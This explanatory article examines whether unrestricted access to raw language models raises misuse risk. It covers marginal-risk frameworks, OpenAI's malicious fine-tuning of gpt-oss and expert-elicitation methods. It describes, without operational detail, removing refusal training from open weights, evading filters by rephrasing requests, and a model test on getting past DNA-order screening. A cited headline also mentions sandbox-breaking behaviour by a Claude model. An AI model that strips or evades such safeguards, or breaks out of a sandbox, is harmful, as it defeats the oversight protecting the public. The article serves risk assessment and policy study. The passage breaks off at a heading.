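# Do experts agree that unrestricted access to raw language models raises the risk of misuse?

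## Raw models and the ways people get access to them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write software, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that sell them also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. A raw model has no working safeguards of this kind. Companies keep raw models for their own testing and give a few outside specialists temporary access, and anyone with a reasonably good computer can download one of the thousands available on public websites.

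People who work on AI, biosecurity, cybersecurity and policy disagree about how dangerous unrestricted access to raw language models is. Some of the disagreement is real, and some comes from people answering different questions. One person may believe that such access makes misuse (deliberate harm with a model's help) more likely, but only trivially. Another may think the increase is large and still oppose restrictions because of their drawbacks. The terms "raw model" and "access" are also ambiguous, since each covers several arrangements with quite different risks.

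### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple calculating units connected in layers. What the network learns is stored in the strengths of those connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. When training ends, the weights are a large file of numbers, and anyone with that file and the hardware to run it has the model.

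In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text. Anthropic pretrained its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, according to their system card (the technical report that accompanies a release). The model learns grammar, programming, history and a good deal of virology at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

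Instruction training turns a raw model into an assistant. The developer shows the model many requests with good replies, and rewards the replies that people prefer, until the model does what the user asked. Refusal training uses much the same methods to teach it to decline certain requests. Companies do not always separate the two. Anthropic, for example, describes one course of post-training, aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits a document it calls Claude's constitution. But developers do keep versions that follow instructions and have no training to refuse. These are usually called helpful-only models, and they are mainly used for testing. When Anthropic tested how much Mythos 5.1 could help someone build a biological weapon, its testers generally used a helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the scores and hidden what the model could do.

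The other safeguards are outside the weights, in the service the company builds around the model. Filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The company also checks who holds an account, keeps records of use, and bans people. All of these safeguards can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends combining several imperfect safeguards because users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it up.

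SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the biological risks of AI models, received several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its public release on 17 November 2026. The variants shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task in which the model was asked to get past the checks that commercial suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA. With full production safeguards, the model refused every request. An early variant with the biological filters switched off refused 2.1% of them, so nearly all the protection came from the filters and almost none from the model's own training. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request even with the filters off. A variant that SecureBio calls "railfree", which had neither the filters nor the training to refuse, refused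 no requests.

In the same assessment, safeguards changed which questions were answered but made hardly any difference to how good the answers were. On a test of hard questions about practical virology, the four variants that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered, against 21.6% for human experts.

The last kind of raw model is made by people outside the original company. After a developer publishes the weights of a refusal-trained model, someone else can download them, alter them to remove most of the refusals, and share the result. The published weights don't include the company's filters or account checks. The altered model keeps its instruction training, so it behaves much like a helpful-only model.

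| | Follows instructions reliably | Training to refuse | Filters and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | None | Only if somebody runs it as a service |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | None | Only if somebody runs it as a service |
| Model with its safeguards removed | Yes | Undone | None once downloaded |
| Commercial assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who may use a model, and on what terms

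Who can use a model is a separate question from whether it is raw or has been trained as an assistant. A company can keep a polite assistant locked in its own data centre, and it can put a base model on the internet for anyone to use. People often conflate the two questions when they talk about "releasing" models.

Internal use is the most restrictive form of access, since only the developer's staff can use the model. Vetted access also admits identified outsiders with an approved purpose. It can be temporary, as with SecureBio's loan of the railfree GPT-6.2 Astra, or ongoing. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, with fewer refusals, after considering indicators of their governance and safety.

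Most people use language models through a monitored service. The public can sign up, but the weights stay on computers that the company controls or contracts for, and requests are sent there. The company can therefore filter requests, keep records, close accounts, or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Fable models, for safety monitoring. Some business customers object, and the company is introducing a system that runs the automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage.

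Publishing a model's weights is the least restrictive way to give people access to it, because anyone can then download, run and alter the model. In *Beyond the Binary*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that this is less open than "open source" in the traditional sense, because developers often hold back the training data and much of the code. But the weights are what matter for misuse. Once they are published, the developer cannot take them back or see what people do with them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited. They want developers to publish weights only where there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

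A company can't reverse the step from a monitored service to open weights, as it can the other steps. If it admits too many people through a vetting scheme or sets its filters too loosely, it can quickly tighten either one.

### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of the company's system cards, says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

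Fable's filters catch most biology research and high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points) and writing code that exploits a flaw. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an older Claude model then answers in Fable's place, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. Such filters also catch honest people. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology), and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped people who posed no threat.

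Filters can also make a model perform worse on ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the previous version scored 60.9% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 as Mythos and 55.8% as Fable, though the weights were identical. The company says the safeguards probably lower Fable's results by handing some tasks to weaker models.

Mythos is a model with safeguards, some of which are relaxed for vetted users in particular fields. The raw version of the same model is the helpful-only snapshot, which the public cannot apply to use. The Anthropic system card for the 5.1 models at one point describes Mythos as having "no safeguards", but earlier it says that Mythos relaxes *certain* safeguards. In testing, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did, and the scheme for life scientists leaves every safeguard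 outside their field in place.

### Four cases

The distinction between model and access earns its keep in cases where the two point in different directions.

A base model is raw in the sense that nobody has trained it to refuse requests, but a company can still restrict access by offering it through a monitored service. The company can put a filter in front of the model, read the logs and cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack. If the company does monitor use, the risk of misuse is lower than it would be with unrestricted access. A service that asks for no identity and keeps no records would carry more risk.

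Releasing the weights of a refusal-trained model can amount to giving unrestricted access to a raw model, because users can edit the weights to remove the refusals. When first downloaded, the model will decline to help with a nerve agent. It remains guarded for users who don't know how to edit it or where to find a copy that someone else has edited. Other users can get a raw model after a delay, the length of which depends on how much skill the alteration takes.

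Giving a vetted biologist access to a helpful-only model is close to what OpenAI did with SecureBio. The model may be as dangerous as any in existence, and more useful to a criminal than a base model, because it does what the user asks. But the developer knows the user, has agreed to the purpose and can end the access. The remaining risks are ordinary institutional ones, such as a dishonest user, a stolen password or sloppy vetting. People who oppose unrestricted access to raw models quite often support this kind of controlled access, which is consistent with their position.

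Both conditions hold when people can download a base model anonymously. The model has not been trained to refuse requests, nobody vets or monitors the people who use it, and the release cannot be undone. This is a clear case of what the experts are being asked about, but it has a complication that the other three cases lack, which is that a base model is awkward to use, and perhaps that awkwardness is itself a safeguard.

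### Is a base model harder to misuse?

There are two reasons to think so. Base models often fail to do as the user asks, and, more surprisingly, some of them refuse.

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without the later stages of training, which were commonly assumed to be the only source of refusal. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to each of three small base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google and LLaMA 1 7B from Meta (the last figure in each name is the number of weights, in billions). They counted the replies that opened with stock phrases of refusal. On average the base models refused 48% of the requests, while chat versions of the same models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were reacting to the content rather than refusing at random.

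Raw models may have learned to refuse requests from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 date from after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, by which time the internet contained many transcripts of chatbots refusing requests. However, LLaMA 1 learned almost entirely from older text and still refused about half the requests, though more curtly than its chat version. Readers of the study also questioned whether these were base models in the traditional sense. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and Alibaba added synthetic text and worked examples of instructions to the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. The researchers accepted this as a limitation.

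A tester then tried Pythia 12B, a model whose training data is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When the tester added an opening line describing a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them, often by responding that it did not understand. A base model continues a text, and if the text so far suggests a well-mannered assistant, a refusal is a likely continuation. This safeguard therefore depends on the prompt. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to the prompt can change them a lot.

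In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, however, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that base models can produce output as harmful as that of models deliberately tuned for malicious purposes. The two findings are compatible because a model can refuse half of a set of blunt requests and still give a determined user what they want.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, with between half a billion and 70 billion weights, so the 48% may not apply to a base model from 2026. Newer evidence comes from a related kind of raw model. The helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 still refused, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of harmful or sensitive biology tasks, which Anthropic judged too few to affect its conclusions. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra refused no requests on the task of evading DNA checks. A habit of refusing therefore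 seems to survive in some raw models, but inconsistently.

Raw models have probably become less awkward to use. If developers now mix instructions and synthetic dialogue into pretraining, as Alibaba did with Qwen2, the base model behaves more like an assistant. One commenter on the refusal study noted that the Qwen2 base models did about as well on standard benchmarks as their instruction-trained versions. A person who has a base model's weights can also train it to follow instructions without training it to refuse. This takes some skill and money, which is a real barrier for a beginner but only a low one for a competent programmer.

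### What people actually download

A beginner, though, has little reason to bother with a base model. Ready-made alternatives are plentiful.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the best recent count of models that somebody deliberately altered to remove their safeguards. 10a Labs, a security firm, searched Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, and found 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 repackaged copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. Most of the copies were in compressed formats that run on ordinary home computers. These figures count entries on the website, and several entries can hold the same weights, so there are fewer distinct models. An AI model sorted the entries and will have wrongly included some and missed others.

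*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, made an earlier count using different search methods. It identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on the same site. New ones appeared at a rate of 42 a month in April 2023 and 872 a month in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged about one in six of them as unsuitable for a general audience. The two totals don't form a time series, but the counts show the same order of magnitude and direction of change.

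Growth has since sped up. 10a Labs estimates that people published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when a tool appeared that automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. At least 1,055 accounts had produced one or more. People now largely don't need the skill once required to remove the refusal training from an open-weight model they have downloaded.

A large supply of these models does not necessarily create a large danger. About 41% of the entries had between three and eight billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and models of that size are much less capable than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI keep on their own computers. Plenty of the demand is also innocent or merely seedy. When 10a Labs looked at 1,643 pieces of software built around these models, general chatbots made up the largest group, at 37%. It classed 25% of the software as explicitly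 malicious, meant for things like fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

Still, the supply is hard to shrink, even though three accounts made more than half of the repackaged copies. One of those accounts had disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, by the time 10a Labs published. But copies exist under other accounts and on other websites, and taking down an original does not remove them. Any estimate of a new release's marginal risk, the danger it would add, has to assume that people already have these models on their hard drives.

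## What it means for access to raise misuse risk

Whether access to a raw model raises the risk of misuse depends on what you compare it with. Free access to a capable model might help a would-be poisoner a good deal compared with a world without language models, but it might not help at all if the poisoner downloaded an equally good one last year. Experts who disagree about the risk are often making different comparisons, and they don't always say which.

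Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Absolute risk is the total amount. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, define marginal risk as the difference between that total and the risk under some baseline. The baseline might be a world with no AI, or the world as it stood last week.

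Uplift is the narrower idea of how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers can measure it directly, as they have in a laboratory trial in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that people often call studies of marginal risk "uplift studies", but uplift and marginal risk can differ. If a model made novices far better at a task that is no obstacle to real attackers, the uplift would be large but the marginal risk would be zero.

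### Attempts, success and harm

A rough formula helps to keep these ideas apart:

expected harm per year ≈ attempts per year × chance that each attempt succeeds × harm done by a success

Access can change any of the three terms. More people may try, those who would have tried anyway may succeed more often, and a competent attacker may do more damage. Better defences reduce the risk, mostly by lowering the chance of success.

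Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to cause a disaster that would kill 10,000, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 1%, and the expected toll is 100 deaths. If someone then publishes a raw model that triples each attacker's chance of success, the yearly chance rises to about 3% and the expected toll to 300 deaths.

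| Invented situation | Attempts a year | Chance each succeeds | Yearly chance of a disaster | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No raw model | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% | 100 |
| One public raw model | 100 | 3 in 10,000 | about 3% | 300 |
| One public raw model, which also doubles the attempts | 200 | 3 in 10,000 | about 6% | 600 |
| Two equally capable public raw models | 100 | 3 in 10,000 | about 3% | 300 |

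(Simple multiplication works here because the chances are small. The exact formula for at least one success in N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives 0.995% and 2.96% for the first two rows.)

Tripling the chance of success is harder than it sounds, because an attack usually has several steps and fails if any of them fails. If a model doubles the chance of getting through one step and doesn't change the others, the overall chance doubles. But if attackers already got through that step nine times in ten, even perfect help with it raises the overall chance by only a ninth. So a model that explains the easy steps well may do little for an attacker who can't grow the organism for a biological attack.

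Quantitative models of AI risk follow the same logic in more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits a scenario into separate quantities and first estimates each one as if nobody used a language model, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. It then estimates how much language models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for crimes such as a ransomware attack on a small business. It defines marginal risk as the difference in risk between attackers making no significant use of AI and all of them making full use of it. This is a sensible way to estimate how AI as a whole affects crime, but it can't show how much one more model would add.

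### When a second model adds nothing

In the last row of the table, someone publishes a second raw model exactly as capable as the first. The attackers already had what they needed, so the yearly chance of a disaster stays at about 3%, and the marginal risk of the second release is close to zero. The absolute risk is still three times what it was before either model existed. It is therefore true both that raw models have tripled the risk and that the latest release added almost nothing to it.

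The near-zero figure depends on conditions that may not hold. Williams and colleagues list three while discussing a slightly different decision, whether a company may relax its safeguards because a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. Attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold, since attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using either alone.

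The same conditions apply to a second public release. Suppose only half of the 100 invented attackers had heard of the first model, which was little known and hard to install. It would have raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. If the second model is no more capable but is famous and easy to run, the other half will use it and the chance will reach 3%, so the second release will add as much risk as the first.

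### The six-step framework

In 2023 people made many alarming claims about open-weight models, but few of the claims came with a baseline. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) called marginal risk, the risk these models add beyond a baseline, the critical question. It named two possible baselines: closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and older technology such as search engines. Two months later, most of the same researchers and some others turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which lists six things that an analysis of misuse has to cover. ("Foundation models" include image generators as well as language models.) The US government adopted marginal risk as a test for open-weight models later that year.

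The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would do what and with what resources. A lone hacker and an intelligence service need different kinds of help. The analyst then assesses the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens without open models, and the existing defences. For example, an email written by a language model still has to get past the spam filter that catches emails written by people.

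The analyst can only then ask what open models add. A model adds little if it gives facts that are already on Wikipedia. The analyst can also compare an open model with a more restricted release, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. The comparison has to reflect how the closed service actually works, including how often people get around its safeguards.

The fifth step is to assess how easily society could build new defences, because existing ones only show how well it is protected now. For instance, defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

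Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published analyses, each of a different kind of misuse, against the six steps. Only a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered all six.

| Step | What the analysis has to establish | Studies, out of seven, that fully did so |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | 6 |
| Existing risk | How much of the harm occurs without open models | 1 |
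| Existing defences | What already stops it, and how well | 1 |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | 1 |
| Ease of defence | Whether new defences could absorb the addition | 1 |
| Uncertainty | What the analysis takes for granted | 3 |

Four of the seven studies offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues, was about people without training obtaining pandemic pathogens, but it did not compare the model's help with what they could find online. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of spreading it, such as running fake accounts and evading moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think that cost is probably larger.

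They also assessed the marginal risk of open models themselves in two cases. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. The risk was considerable, in their view, for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image generators can run on a phone or laptop, their safeguards are easy to remove, and once someone has adapted one to depict a particular person, a non-expert can use it.

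Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, only insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the risk. Such a study doesn't show that the risk is low either. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, went a little further and called panic about open release unwarranted, because they had found very little evidence that open language models help bad actors more than closed ones do. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence on the models of early 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model. The low rating for software flaws was based on the explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

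The framework's creators acknowledge that it does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits and can't account for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger of the two. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter first.

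The OpenAI researchers therefore took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. Then they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

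They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it.

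In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally slightly better than the other open-weight models. In outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

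Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that the marginal risk was small. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study is fairly convincing as a comparison between models. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so if anything they overstated the lead of gpt-oss. But they measured test scores, mostly on harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Those scores bear on one term of the formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The study does not estimate how many people would try, or how well existing defences such as checks on DNA orders would hold up, so it covers only part of what Kapoor and colleagues ask for. Wallace and colleagues say they were not trying to settle the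 overall level of risk.

### The baseline keeps moving

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel raise a different objection, to the comparison itself. They say OpenAI's approach looks sensible but is "based on a moving target", because OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than whatever else was available at the time. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline for the next developer.

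Small increases in risk compound. Suppose that, starting from the invented yearly risk of 1%, ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the risk by 10% over its previous level. The first release raises it to 1.1%, an increase most people would call negligible. After the tenth, it is about 2.6% (1% × 1.1¹⁰). Each developer can truthfully report adding only 10%. If a single developer had made the whole increase at once, it would have added 160%, and the same test would probably have stopped the release.

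*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that a developer can get any increase in risk past a marginal test by taking smaller steps. The post also imagines ten companies that each add 1% a month, for a total of about 10%. But its author concedes, after a reader's objection, that such sums can overstate the danger. The risk compounds only if the releases keep giving attackers something new. If one model is already enough for an attack, nine near-copies might add almost nothing, and defences may improve in the meantime.

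Open-weight models have kept getting better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of the leading ones from 2026 on hacking tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas for most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network as Claude Opus 4.5 had. AISI did not use OpenAI's tests, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of gpt-oss. Still, a developer that uses GLM-5.2 as its baseline can release a far more capable model than OpenAI could in August 2025 and report the same small margin.

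Published weights can't be recalled, so the baseline doesn't come down again. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month.

One remedy is to compare every release with a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and contrasts it with a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the overall risk grow exponentially, and says that decisions on open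 weights must not depend on a comparison with the developer's previous release.

There is a case for the moving baseline too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could handicap a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. If the dangerous capability is already public, withholding a similar model deprives users of its benefits and protects few people. The Forum also acknowledges that a moving baseline carries a danger, which it calls "risk creep".

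I think the two baselines answer different questions, and a developer needs both answers.

Comparing a new release with today's models shows how much that release would change the risk. To see how much all the releases together have changed it, we need to compare the current risk with the risk at a fixed date. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of open releases reaches a dangerous level without any clear jump.

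The newest attempt to combine the two comes from the Chinese developer Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the marginal comparison but adds fixed "red lines", outcomes that are unacceptable whatever else is on the market. It recommends setting these thresholds lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, and asks developers to review periodically whether small increases have added up. However, it also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. When that frontier moves fast, such a model can still be more dangerous than anything that existed two years earlier, so the framework's safety depends largely on whether developers apply the red lines.

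### How large is a "meaningful" increase?

Company policies rely heavily on words like "meaningful" without quantifying them. Williams and colleagues collected the wording in use in October 2025. OpenAI would relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if this did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Anthropic reasoned in its policy that its own contribution in such a case would be "small". Amazon looked for "material" uplift.

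Meta used a much stricter test, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. By that standard, neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, since an attacker could always have used the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who had jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

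A percentage increase alone doesn't show whether the added risk is meaningful. Tripling a one-in-a-billion chance leaves it tiny. Raising the invented yearly risk from 1% to 1.1% is only a 10% increase, but with 10,000 lives at stake it means ten more expected deaths a year. So it makes more sense to state the increase in percentage points, together with the harm in question. Koessler and colleagues suggest limits of this form, such as a cap on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

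Other industries set numerical limits on such risks. According to Koessler and colleagues, under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The step from 1% to 1.1% adds 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the upper nuclear limit, and the disaster would kill thousands. The measures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who calls that step negligible is using a much looser standard than a nuclear regulator would.

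Nobody can measure AI risk that finely. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates so unreliable that they would use risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra precautions. Incident records won't help much with rare disasters, either. An annual risk of 1% implies one expected disaster in a century, and a risk of 1.1% implies 1.1. The decision whether to publish the weights comes long before the records could reveal that difference, so it rests on tests of separate steps and on expert judgement.

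## How expert opinion is gathered and when it counts as consensus

Hardly anyone understands every step between the release of a model and a disaster. A model builder knows what a raw model can do and how easy its safeguards are to remove. A virologist knows where laboratory work goes wrong, and an intelligence analyst knows who might attempt an attack and with what resources. A forecaster may know little about any of these subjects but has practice estimating probabilities from scattered evidence. Anyone who asks experts whether access raises risk has to choose among these people, and the choice can affect the answer.

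*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people are very scarce. Some saw skilled generalist forecasters as a partial substitute, but others doubted that this would work for highly technical questions. Experts in different fields may also have little contact with each other. According to International Security's policy brief *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited and ad hoc contact with scientific advisers.

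Organisers usually select experts by their credentials. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts, who each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. This filter is sensible, but credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in which 123 life science professionals rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions in their field, then answered the questions. Participants largely agreed on who the best experts were, sometimes after introductions of about a minute each. But their ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant in any workshop. After discussion, the group's average answers were about as accurate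 as those of its most highly regarded member, or more accurate.

This is a good reason to ask a fairly broad group. However, Burgman and colleagues asked questions whose answers they could look up, which isn't possible for the yearly risk of a man-made pandemic.

### Agreement scales and the Delphi method

The quickest way to collect opinions is an agreement scale. The expert reads a statement, such as "unrestricted access to raw models raises the risk of misuse", and picks a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Hundreds of people can do this in a few minutes. Their answers show which way opinion leans but not how large the experts think the risk is, since one person who ticks "agree" may be thinking of a one-in-a-million chance and another of a one-in-ten chance.

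The organisers also have to decide how much agreement counts as consensus. Most of the evidence on this comes from health research, where such studies are common. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 of them and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of the panel agreeing. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* cites a review in which the required percentage ranged from 20% to 100%. The number of points on the rating scale can also matter. In one comparison that used a 75% threshold throughout, a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least, but the researchers had also counted a different number of points as agreement on each scale.

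*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* points out that "consensus" can mean that people agree with a statement or that they agree with each other. If every panel member ticks "neither agree nor disagree", they agree with each other, but nobody has endorsed the statement. For some of their questions, Saeri and colleagues used a strict version of the second meaning, which required at least 90% of the answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

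In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert receives the same background material and privately gives an answer with a written explanation. The organiser removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers, including the main arguments for higher and lower figures. The experts can then revise their answers, and the organiser may repeat the process once or twice. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and showed participants charts of the group's answers and its anonymous comments.

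A Delphi study can separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, because experts who read a question differently will usually reveal it in their reasons. It can't show that the final answer is correct. A three-round study also usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and by then the AI models the experts had in mind may be out of date.

### The IDEA protocol

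IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a version of the Delphi method in which the experts talk to each other but still give their estimates privately. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, explain the steps for people running clinical trials of rare-disease treatments, where data are also scarce. They recommend 10 to 20 experts.

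Each expert first studies the evidence alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value of the quantity, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Someone estimating how much unrestricted access to a raw model adds to the yearly chance of a disaster might give a low of 0.01 percentage points, a high of 3 points, a best estimate of 0.2 points and a confidence of 70%. Asking for the lowest and highest values separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

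A facilitator then displays the estimates without names, and the group discusses them. Everyone answers the four questions again in private, and an analyst combines the second set of answers mathematically, so the group can produce a number without its members having to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biology, deliberately did not seek consensus during the discussion, because peer pressure can distort individual judgements.

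IDEA shows how uncertain each expert is and how far the experts differ. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee accurate beliefs, and they advise checking the experts' estimates against the trial's results. The equivalent check on estimates of catastrophic risk would require data from a catastrophe.

### Questions that begin with "if"

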